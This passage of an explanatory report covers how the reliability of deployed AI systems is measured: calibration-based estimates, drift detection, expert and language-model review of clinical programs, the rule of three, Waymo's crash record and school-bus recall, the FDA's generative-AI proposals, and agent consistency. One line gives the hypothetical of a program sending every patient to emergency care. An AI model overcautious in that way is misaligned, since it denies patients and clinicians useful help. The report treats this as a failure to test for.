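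Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to other metrics in *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence*. The predicted risks of the flagged patients add up to the expected number of correct alerts, and those of the unflagged patients add up to the expected number of missed cases. These totals give estimates of PPV and sensitivity.

The clot program from the earlier example shows what happens when the probabilities are wrong. Its predicted risks were all twice the real ones.

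| | Estimated from the predicted risks | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 80 | 40 |
| Missed cases | 20 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 91% | 88% |
| PPV | 53% | 27% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% |

The accuracy estimate is only three points too high. *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kuberski and colleagues, 2024) proves that the error in such an estimate cannot exceed the average calibration error, which is five points here. But that average covers all 1,000 patients, and the largest errors are among the 150 whom the program flagged, so the PPV estimate is 26 points too high. The sensitivity estimate is correct only by coincidence, because doubling every risk doubles the estimated numbers of both correct alerts and missed cases.

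If the hospital used the recalibrated risks from earlier, the estimated PPV would be 26%, which is almost exactly right. But the recalibration required outcome labels, and the recalibrated risks stay accurate only until the data drift again. Calibration often deteriorates even when the model still ranks patients well, so this estimate is likely to be wrong just when the hospital needs it.

Białek and colleagues try to keep the calibration current without new labels by recalibrating the model on old labelled cases, giving more weight to those that resemble today's patients. In tests on more than 900 combinations of models and US census datasets, their method gave better estimates than the alternatives. The method assumes that P(Y|X) has not changed, so it would be right at hospital A and wrong at hospital B. Kivimäki (2025), in *Confidence-based monitoring*, adds that it may fail when new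 patients have inputs that never occurred in the old data.

*Average thresholded confidence*, which Garg and colleagues introduced, estimates a model's accuracy on new cases without requiring calibrated probabilities. An analyst takes old cases with known outcomes and sets a confidence threshold so that the share of cases above it equals the model's accuracy on those cases. If the model was correct on 880 of 1,000 old cases, the threshold is the confidence level that 880 of the 1,000 exceed, say 0.70. If only 820 of 1,000 new cases exceed 0.70, the estimated accuracy is 82%. In tests on image and text benchmarks, the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

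The method assumes that the share of cases above the threshold will keep matching the share the model gets right. This fails if the model becomes confidently wrong. An X-ray network that learned to rely on a marker at the edge of the image may be just as confident at a hospital where the marker is unrelated to disease.

*Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts* (Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues, 2025) tested both approaches, and a third based on the change in average confidence, on three public X-ray collections. The researchers trained networks to detect three conditions. The estimates of accuracy were off by an average of 0.7 percentage points on new images from the collection a network was trained on, and by about five points on images from the other two. A hospital could not rely on an estimate with an error that large to detect a five-point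 drop in accuracy.

The researchers also varied the share of patients with fluid around the lungs from 5% to 95%, and every method performed poorly. In another test, they added white bars to the images so that the network would learn to use them as a shortcut. When they made the shortcut misleading, the estimates fell along with the network's actual performance, but not by enough. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) observes that researchers have mostly studied such estimates under strong assumptions about the source of the change, whereas in practice the population and data quality may change together.

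### The arrival of COVID-19

Researchers could test drift detection on the COVID-19 pandemic, a large, sudden change with a known date. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario. They monitored a network that detects 14 findings, and used MMD to compare samples of 500 images from different months. The test, which combined the images with the network's outputs, detected the arrival of COVID-19 after a delay, although the network's average AUROC hardly changed.

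The stable AUROC is only limited evidence that this was a false alarm. Software had extracted the outcome labels from radiologists' reports, and a new disease can change how radiologists write those reports. COVID-19 was also not one of the 14 findings, so the AUROC could not show whether the network was handling the new patients sensibly. Kore and colleagues recommend testing the model again after such an alarm, which seems right. An alarm in March 2020 would have justified having a radiologist spend an afternoon checking the network, even if the network turned out to be fine.

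Smaller changes were much harder to detect. When the researchers compared samples of 4,000 images, replacing 5% of one sample with images of patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger an alarm, but it took 30% for patients aged 65 and over. They could not explain the difference. With 500 images, even a large increase in the share of men was far from statistically significant. A small hospital might need months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

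The number of alerts, a much simpler signal, changed sharply in the same period. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts from the first version of Epic's sepsis model before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case.

| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 | −35% |
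| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 | +43% |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% | More than doubled |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which removed many of the healthier patients. That alone would have left at most 953 alerts a day and raised the share to about 14%. The other 410 or so alerts a day probably came from an influx of sicker patients, many of them with COVID-19.

Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and COVID-19 can itself cause sepsis, so the extra alerts may have been no less accurate than the earlier ones. But the University of Michigan's nurses were getting more alerts than they could handle, and in April 2020 the hospital switched the alerts off. It could decide this without knowing the PPV, because even accurate alerts are a problem if staff have no time to respond. Any hospital can chart its daily alerts without outcome labels.

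In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) checked whether detected changes were harmful. They built a model that predicts death within two weeks, using records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals, and ran an MMD test on its outputs over a moving 14-day window. The test detected a change in April 2020, during the first wave of COVID-19, although a comparison of the whole pandemic period with earlier years had found none.

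The test also detected changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests, D-dimer and BNP (a marker of heart failure). Those changes were associated with a drop of about 0.12 in the model's AUROC for patients with respiratory disease. The test detected no shift when two other hospitals upgraded their troponin test, which doctors use to diagnose heart attacks. Updating the model whenever the monitoring test detected a shift improved the model's performance during the pandemic.

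Subasri and colleagues simulated all of this on past records, as most researchers in the field do. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a computer-based feasibility study, refers to only "a small number" of recent reports of monitoring in live use. These methods therefore have some support as early warnings, but there is little evidence of how often their alarms would help or distract staff in a working hospital.

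### Reviewing a random sample

As a practical compromise, the hospital creates some outcome labels each month by drawing a random sample of cases and having an expert decide whether the program's output was right. The sample size comes from the formula for estimating sensitivity, with p set to the error rate and the margin d set to three percentage points.

| Expected error rate | Cases to review |
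|---|---|
| 5% | 203 |
| 10% | 385 |
| 50%, or unknown | 1,068 |

A radiologist needs about 19 hours to review 385 X-rays at three minutes each. The number of X-rays needed hardly depends on how many patients the hospital has, so the burden is much heavier for a small clinic than for a large hospital.

A hospital can get more precise estimates from the same number of reviews by sampling flagged and unflagged patients separately. A random sample of 400 of the clot program's patients would contain about 60 alerts, enough to estimate PPV only to within 11 points. If the hospital instead reviewed 200 flagged and 200 unflagged patients, it could estimate PPV to within about six points. By weighting the two groups by their real shares, 15% and 85%, it could also estimate the overall error rate to within roughly 1.6 points instead of 3.2. It still couldn't estimate sensitivity reliably, because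 the 200 unflagged patients would include only two or three missed clots.

Dolin and colleagues suggest having experts review the cases about which the model is least confident, as a way to find problems with fewer labels. But reviewing only these cases would overstate the error rate for the program as a whole, and the sample would contain few of the confident mistakes that a shortcut produces. A hospital can review some uncertain cases in addition to the random sample and keep the two sets of results separate.

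The sample must also match the current patient population. Suppose a program is wrong for 8% of men and 20% of women, and the hospital always reviews 90 men and 10 women because 90% of its patients were once men. If 90% of its patients are now women, the estimated error rate will still be about 9%, when the true rate is about 19%. Kore and colleagues give this kind of failure as a reason to test inputs for drift even when experts review cases regularly. Drawing each sample at random from current patients avoids the problem.

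A radiologist reviewing the same image as the program can miss the same faint tumour, so the hospital should still compare the reviews with any later diagnoses. Reviewers should also record their own answer before they see the program's, or they may just agree with it.

### Language models as reviewers

A language model could read thousands of patient notes a month and judge whether each of the program's outputs was right. There seems to be no good test of one AI system monitoring another in a hospital. The nearest evidence comes from *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, which describes a system that looks for side effects of cancer immunotherapy in clinical notes. In a three-month silent trial in 2025, it labelled 884 notes and did worse than it had on old records. Its labels matched human review on whether the treatment had caused the problem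 in 87% of notes, on how certain that was in 83%, and on how severe the problem was in 62%.

Agreement of 87% is too low to measure rare errors well. Suppose a reviewing model catches 87% of a program's wrong outputs and wrongly rejects 13% of its right ones. If the program is wrong 5% of the time, the reviewer will reject 0.05 × 0.87 + 0.95 × 0.13, or about 17% of outputs. If the program's error rate doubles to 10%, the reviewer will reject about 20%, so the hospital would see only a small rise from a figure that was already more than three times the true error rate.

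An expert can correct this by reviewing a random subset of the same cases:

estimated error = share the model rejects overall + (share the expert rejects − share the model rejects, on the subset)

If the model rejects 14% of all outputs, and its rejection rate on the subset is four points higher than the expert's, the estimated error rate is 10%. This correction removes the model's bias if the expert is right, but it saves work only if the two agree often enough. With a true error rate of 10% and a subset of 385 cases, the expert's verdicts alone give a margin of error of three points. Adding the model's verdicts narrows the margin to about 2.2 points if the two disagree on 5% of cases, but widens it to about 3.6 points if they disagree on 13%. In the second case, the hospital would do better to use the expert's verdicts alone.

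The reviewer can also drift. Guan and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 took a radiology exam twice, several months apart, and changed its answers to 25.5% of the questions. Current models are far more capable, but their makers still update them, and an update to the reviewer could look like a change in the program under review. A hospital should fix the reviewer's version where it can and repeat the expert's check after every change. If the reviewer and the program rely on the same model, they may also make the same mistakes, and only the subset of cases checked by the expert would expose them. Rao and colleagues list the balance between automated and human-validated monitoring as an open question.

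## How much use it takes to show that failures are rare

A monthly review of 385 cases can measure an error rate of about 10%, but it would have a 96% chance of finding no instances of an error that occurs once in 10,000 cases. People expect some systems, driverless cars above all, to fail even less often, and the rarer the failure, the more use it takes to show how rare it is.

### The rule of three

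Suppose a system fails with probability p on each use, and the uses are independent. The chance of n uses in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper bound on p is the value at which such a run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After n uses without a failure, an analyst can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. *Missing data as data* credits this *rule of three* to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug companies apply it to side effects that never appeared in their trials. If none of 600 patients had a side effect, it could still affect up to one patient in 200. Similarly, a review that finds no errors in 385 cases shows only that the error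 rate is probably below 0.8%.

### Matching human drivers

In 2016 RAND, a US research institute, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and crashes killed 32,719 of them in 2013, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports RAND's result as 275 million miles, which is 3 divided by that rate. A fleet would have to drive that far without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour around the clock would take about twelve and a half years. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a fleet could show the same for injuries by driving 3.9 million miles without one.

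Even a fleet twice as safe as human drivers would probably fail this test, because it would average 1.5 deaths per 275 million miles and have a 78% chance of at least one over that distance. After one death, it would need about 435 million miles in total to support the same claim, and after two, about 578 million.

No company can drive that far before it starts selling rides, so the evidence about deaths has to come from public use. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) cites Bishop and colleagues, who argue that "confidence bootstrapping" is inevitable, in which a company releases a few cars and uses their record to justify releasing more. The early claims could be wrong, so Bishop and colleagues propose a way to limit the risk while the fleet grows.

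### The operational design domain

A driverless car's counterpart to an intended-use statement is its *operational design domain*, the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its maker designed it to drive. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, describes its system as "Level 4" on the industry's scale. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the US transport accident investigators (NTSB), explains that a Level 4 system does all the driving without a human ready to take over, but only in restricted areas or conditions.

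A company can shrink the domain quickly when it finds a fault. According to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, Waymo learned that its cars might drive into standing water on faster roads, and by April 20, 2026 it had tightened the weather limits on every affected car while it worked on a permanent fix. Waymo also restricted freeway driving, according to NHTSA, in another 2026 recall over cars that could enter closed freeway construction zones and keep driving at speed. The restriction did not end the problem, and KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that California ordered the company off the state's freeways in November, after encounters with construction zones on Highway 101.

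Crash rates depend heavily on where a car is driven. By Waymo's estimates, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles on the San Francisco streets its cars use, but 1.95 on the equivalent streets in Phoenix. A driverless car with a rate of 3 in San Francisco would have less than half the rate of human drivers there but a higher rate than human drivers in Phoenix, so a fair comparison needs human drivers on similar roads. RAND's national death rate gives a good idea of the scale of the problem, but it is not the right target for a city taxi because it includes freeways and country roads.

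### Waymo's record

Waymo's own researchers wrote the main peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). They found that over 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel, Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had, and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections.

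According to Waymo, the total had reached 271.3 million miles by June 2026. Most of those miles were in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles, and the rest were in Austin and Atlanta.

| Crashes with | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85% to 99%) |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77% to 85%) |
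| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79% to 85%) |

The counts are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes. The intervals account for random variation in the number of Waymo crashes, but not for uncertainty in the human figures.

The reduction varies a great deal by type of crash. These are the main types among crashes with any reported injury:

| Type | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
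|---|---|---|---|
| Single vehicle | 2 | 72 | 97% |
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 15 | 404 | 96% |
| Pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| Cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% |
| Motorcycle | 8 | 43 | 82% |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 88 | 169 | 48% |

Rear-end crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, probably because software can't control the driver behind. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) studied federal crash reports from all driverless operators, though most of the reports were Waymo's. In the more severe rear-end crashes, other vehicles hit the driverless car about eight times as often as it hit them. The driverless car could provoke some of those crashes by braking abruptly, but Jang found no sign of this in the data.

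Waymo's researchers built the human benchmark from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where its cars operate. They included only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road Waymo's cars use. This left out freeways, so the reductions don't apply to freeway driving. They also gave more weight to the areas where Waymo's cars drive most.

They also counted vehicles in crashes rather than crashes. If two drivers cover 100 miles each and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. A driverless fleet's crash rate is calculated the second way. The average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing the fleet's rate with the number of crashes per mile would make the fleet look nearly twice as dangerous as it is.

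### How well the comparison holds up

Federal researchers estimate that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, and Waymo raises the human injury-crash rate to allow for this. The estimate is national and may be wrong for Phoenix or San Francisco. Without the adjustment, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, but Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower, compared with 82% lower with the adjustment. Waymo makes no such adjustment for crashes involving airbag deployment or serious injury, so any under-reporting of those would make human drivers look safer than they are.

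A less obvious problem is that a crash involving an empty car has fewer people to injure. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved a car with no passengers. Among the more severe crashes, 28% of those involving driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. Counting only driverless cars with passengers raised the 28% to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the difference. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in a crash, inside its car or not, and that airbags deploy whether or not a seat is occupied. The second point is persuasive because the reduction in crashes that deploy an airbag is also 82%.

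The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. A sober, attentive driver would be a harder standard, but nobody records how many miles such people drive. Waymo also can't adjust the benchmark for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

A more basic objection is that the company supplies the data. Operators must report crashes to NHTSA, which can investigate omissions, but the operators write the descriptions themselves. Jang had a language model classify crashes from these descriptions. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had hit the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven that way. Operators also don't have to report how far their cars drive. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily and other companies do not, so outsiders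 cannot calculate those companies' crash rates.

Outside analysts have also found large reductions in crashes. Jang reports that Teoh and colleagues at IIHS, a safety institute funded by US insurers, found that Waymo's cars had a rate of police-reportable crashes 68% lower than human drivers in the same areas and years. They still relied on Waymo's mileage and crash reports. Insurance claims are a better check on the crash reports, because an injured party has a reason to file a claim whatever the company reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of claims over 25.3 million miles by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo. Property damage claims were 88% lower than for human drivers, and injury claims were 92% lower. Compared with people driving recent cars with modern safety features, the reductions were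 86% and 90%. Waymo's cars very probably do crash less than human drivers on the city streets they use, because otherwise several kinds of data would have to share a large error.

The safety of the current software is harder to judge because the total mixes many versions. Waymo replies that recent miles dominate, and it drove 37% of its total in the first half of 2026. Its crash rate also seems to have fallen, from 0.48 airbag crashes per million miles in an earlier Waymo count (34 in 71.1 million miles) to 0.23 per million in the 200 million miles since then (about 46 crashes). New cities and changes in counting may explain part of the fall.

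No single version of Waymo's software drives enough miles to show firmly that it has fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. A version that is on the road for eight weeks, at two million miles a week, covers 16 million miles. If it has no serious-injury crashes, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.19 per million miles, barely below the human rate of 0.21. Waymo therefore has to judge each new version mainly by tests before release.

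Waymo acknowledges that its cars have still driven too few miles to support a conclusion about deaths. At the national rate, 271 million miles of human driving would result in about three deaths. Waymo does not report deaths separately from serious injuries. It cites instead a simulation of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. The simulation and the 95% reduction in serious-injury crashes make a lower death rate likely, but neither measures the death rate itself.

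### The school-bus recall

US drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for one, then drove around it, close to students who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation based on one media report (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). The agency reasoned that a fleet driving two million miles a week had probably done the same thing elsewhere.

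Waymo's cars include a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the August 20 software version changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. A car waiting for a school bus could then classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 police citations and no collisions, and it installed a fix between November 5 and 17.

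None of this would have appeared in the crash statistics, because nobody was hit. But the fault was repeatable, and it occurred on ordinary city streets where the cars were designed to drive. It also breaks the rule of three's assumption that each mile is an independent trial. Unlike a human driver's bad habit, a software fault affects the whole fleet whenever the same situation arises, so n should be the number of times the cars have met that situation. If a car meets a loading school bus once every 20,000 miles (an invented figure), a million miles of testing includes only 50 of these encounters. Even if the cars passed all 50, by the rule of three the failure rate could still be as high as 6%.

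Incidents continued after the fix. On November 24, 2025, a week after Waymo finished installing it, Topka (2025) wrote to the company on NHTSA's behalf in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*. Austin's schools had documented 19 violations and wanted Waymo to stop driving at the times when children travel, and Topka asked whether it would. Stopping at those times would have removed most school buses from the domain, much as Waymo later removed flooded roads.

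An Austin incident on January 12, 2026 had a different cause. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, the car stopped correctly and prompted a remote assistant to confirm whether it was facing a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers passed the same bus, so people may be no better at this than Waymo's cars. The software fix for the original fault could not have prevented the assistant's mistake, and testing only the driving software would not have revealed it.

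On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, noting that most of the incidents it had identified came after November 17, 2025. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) gives the number of vehicles as 2,895. The faulty version was in wide use for only about two months, and the period since the fix is much longer, so the fix may still have had an effect. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026) reports that Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and police do not cite every violation. For example, the first case that Waymo traced to the fault led to no citation.

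## General-purpose models and agents without a single intended use

Waymo's cars have one task, and the company can list the streets where they do it. A *general-purpose model*, such as the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, has no comparable list of tasks and conditions. Its maker releases it to answer questions, write software, translate letters and do whatever else customers think of. The maker can therefore fill in little more than the last of the eight parts of a checkable reliability claim, which gives the model's version and the dates when it was available.

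A model without a fixed mix of requests has no single error rate. Suppose a chatbot gets 1% of cooking questions wrong and 20% of questions about drug doses. A user who asks 19 cooking questions for every question about a dose will get wrong answers about 2% of the time, while a nurse who asks equal numbers of each will get them 10.5% of the time. Neither rate applies to someone who asks a different mix. Many requests, such as one for a letter of condolence, also have no outcome label, so measures like sensitivity can't be calculated for them. Two editors may disagree about whether a summary omits something important.

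### What makers publish instead

In place of an intended-use statement, makers publish usage policies, behaviour specifications and claims about particular products.

A usage policy lists what customers may not do. OpenAI's policies of October 2025, for example, barred tailored medical or legal advice without a licensed professional's involvement. The rule resembles an exclusion in a device's label, but the permitted uses are not backed by tested performance. Only the company can see how often users break its public policy.

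A behaviour specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution, describes how a model should act, for instance when it should refuse a request or admit uncertainty. Outsiders can test a model against it. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two values, and gave them to twelve models from four companies. The models' answers diverged substantially on over 70,000 of these requests. OpenAI's models broke the company's specification far more often on the requests where they disagreed most with one another. But the language models that graded compliance agreed only moderately with one another, partly because the specification's wording allowed more than one reading. A specification therefore lets testers check a model's behaviour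 in clear cases, but it sets no threshold for how often the model must comply.

Claims about a particular product are the easiest to check, because the company can specify what a general-purpose model leaves open. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes software from UpDoc, a company that follows up patients between visits, as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol. A tester can work through the protocol's rules and then check whether the conversation supplies them with the right facts. Innolitics dates the FDA's clearance to December 2025. Yet a US health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI and none with generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The agency may not count UpDoc's product as generative because its protocol is fixed.

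### The FDA's discussion paper

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, published on August 18, 2026, sets out how the agency might judge these devices. It is a discussion paper, not draft guidance, and it leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency's broader policy on AI devices also began with a discussion paper, in 2019, and that key guidance followed years later.

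The usual approach is to test a device on a representative sample of inputs and outputs. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the FDA's concern that a generative device may have too many inputs and outputs for this to be practical. The agency also lists uncertainty about the bounds of a device's intended use as a risk. Its possible solution borrows from the way doctors qualify. Examiners can't test a medical student on every future case, so they test a range of abilities and then supervise the student's practice.

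The FDA would judge the finished product "as configured and intended to be deployed for real-world use", not the underlying model alone. According to the law firm WSGR, this is because the company's prompts, retrieved documents, safety filters and screen design all affect performance.

The amount of evidence needed would depend on how independently the software acts and how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Independence ranges from providing information, such as a heart-risk score, to directing someone to act, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting autonomously. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) repeats the FDA's example that prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even with similar supervision. Advice to seek emergency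 care would still count as directing the patient even if the software added "talk to your doctor". Because a chat can begin with general information and drift into instructions, the FDA is considering how to assess whole conversations.

Testing before release would start with *benchmarking*, meaning standard tests that involve no patients. Innolitics lists ten elements, and a company would choose the ones that fit its product.

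| Group | What the tests would examine |
|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising and escalating emergencies; staying within scope; expressing uncertainty |
| Clinical proficiency | Medical knowledge; gathering information; calculation; communication |
| Generalizability | Stability over repeated runs and rewordings; performance in different patient groups |
| Agents only | Planning, noticing tool errors, and stopping for human approval before irreversible actions |

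Excessive caution would also count as an error. A program that sent every patient to the emergency department would never miss an emergency, but it would fail the test.

*Clinical confirmation* would follow, by running the product on old records, holding a silent trial, having trained actors play patients, asking clinicians to judge its work on real cases, or carrying out a prospective study, possibly randomised. The FDA would not require a prospective study for every device. For a product that patients use by themselves, the Oxford study is a reason to be wary of the other methods, since its simulated patients did far better than real people.

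An open-ended answer also needs something to compare it with. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) quotes two candidates, a panel of qualified clinicians and "a median clinician in practice". According to WSGR, the FDA also asks whether to compare the device with the care patients would otherwise get, which may be none, and whether to measure the clinician and device as a team. The choice can decide the result. If a program gives unsafe advice in 8% of cases, it passes against a median doctor who does so in 10% and fails against a panel that does so in 3%. (These figures are also invented.)

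Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, objects that the FDA does not discuss how a company should write the design requirements that determine its acceptance criteria. Lenz would settle that before discussing risk or test methods. The objection is serious because a reliability claim needs a threshold, and a long list of abilities to test does not supply one.

### Less evidence before release, more after

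The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks beforehand if monitoring after release were strong. The company would rerun the benchmarks on a schedule and after any relevant change, independent clinicians would review samples of real conversations, and analysts would watch for drift. The agency raises the possibility that AI reviewers could do some of this work.

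Innolitics, which helps companies get devices through FDA review, has argued for this exchange since 2024. It describes a study done before release as a snapshot of one version and one test population. It argues that monitoring catches failures nobody could have predicted, and lets a company pay for much of its evidence after sales begin. The first argument is right about rare failures and later changes. The second describes a benefit to the company that may leave patients worse off.

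Suppose a device gives dangerous advice in 0.5% of conversations. A test of 300 conversations before release has a 22% chance of finding no such case. If clinicians then review 385 real conversations a month, they have an 85% chance of finding at least one in the first month. But if 50,000 patients each have one conversation with the device that month, about 250 of them will receive dangerous advice. If volunteers wrote as patients do, reviewing another 385 test conversations before release would have had the same chance of exposing the fault, and nobody would have acted on the advice. Replacing some testing before release with monitoring afterward is easier to defend where a wrong answer does little harm, or where the failure is too rare for any practical test to find.

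Lenz notes that FDA guidance already allows data collected after release to settle some remaining questions about effectiveness, but that the agency has been reluctant to use this option. The agency is now trying something similar in a small pilot called TEMPO, which MedTech Dive reports exempts companies from authorisation before release while they collect real-world data. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy over the phone through an AI voice agent.

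### The replies

The FDA took comments until October 19, 2026. It received more than 500, and commenters gave widely differing advice, according to *GenAI* by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, health care providers and device companies all commented.

In the main business reply, *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two scales but rejects the analogy with doctors. It asks the FDA to test the specific tasks in a device's intended use, because "competency" implies a general ability that the software may lack. It also wants worked examples of where devices fall on each scale, because without them companies could classify similar products differently or design a product to fall just below a boundary.

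The argument about competency is sound, since exam scores poorly predicted how well the public did with chatbots in the Oxford study. But the practical difference is smaller than it looks, because the FDA would also choose its tests by intended use. The Chamber is less convincing when it asks the agency not to presume that software for patients is riskier than software for clinicians. It argues correctly that the risk depends on the safeguards between an output and a medical decision, but a clinician's judgment is often the main safeguard, and a patient at home doesn't have it.

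*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing health care providers want makers held responsible for safety and performance, arguing that makers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. The American Medical Association has called more generally for oversight proportionate to risk. Opinions divided similarly when the FDA asked earlier about monitoring AI devices of every kind. MedTech Dive reported that patients wanted stronger reporting, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do it, and device companies wanted the agency to rely on its existing rules.

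None of these proposals would apply to a chatbot that falls outside the definition of a medical device. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that the FDA should oversee chatbots more closely whether or not companies market them for health. Covington notes that the discussion paper does not settle which generative functions count as devices. A company could therefore face extensive tests for a narrow medical product while millions of people ask a general chatbot the same questions.

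### Consistency across repeated attempts

The repeated runs on the FDA's list measure *consistency*, the extent to which a system gives the same result when it repeats a task under the same conditions. For an agent, a useful measure is the chance that it completes a task k times in a row. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, that chance is pᵏ. An agent that succeeds on 90% of single attempts has a 0.9⁸, or 43%, chance of succeeding eight times in a row. To raise that chance to 95%, it would need to succeed on 99.4% of single attempts.

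Most benchmarks report an average over many tasks, and an average of 90% doesn't determine the answer.

| How success varies among tasks | Average | Eight in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Every task succeeds 90% of the time | 90% | 43% |
| Half succeed always, half 80% of the time | 90% | 58% |
| 90% succeed always, 10% never | 90% | 90% |

The 43% is the lowest possible figure for that average. The agent in the last row is much easier to use safely, because its owner can learn which tasks not to give it. A successful trial of the agent in the first row gives little assurance that it will succeed at the same task the next day.

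Measuring this takes repetition. If an agent succeeds c times in n attempts at a task, an unbiased estimate of its chance of k successes in a row is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. Four successes in five attempts give C(4, 2) / C(5, 2), or 60%, for two in a row. Five attempts can't give an estimate for eight in a row without further assumptions.

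Yao, Shinn and colleagues introduced the measure in *τ-bench* (2024), where agents served simulated customers. In the shop tasks, GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of single attempts but completed fewer than 25% of tasks eight times in a row. If all the tasks had been equally hard, it would have completed only about 2% of them eight times in a row, so it must have succeeded reliably on some tasks and rarely on others.

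That model is now very old. In their tests of newer agents, Rabanser and colleagues also measured how well agents coped with altered conditions, whether their confidence predicted their success, and how harmful their failures were. They found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. A buyer therefore can't assume that a model with a higher average score is more consistent.

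The length of task a model can handle also depends on the required success rate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of a software task by how long it takes a skilled person, then estimates the length at which a model succeeds with a given probability. Its November 2025 estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate, but only 27 minutes at 80%. Current models complete much longer tasks, but the gap between these estimates still explains how a model can be impressive in a demonstration and frustrating to someone who needs the work done properly four times out of five.

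### Passing the tests and doing the job

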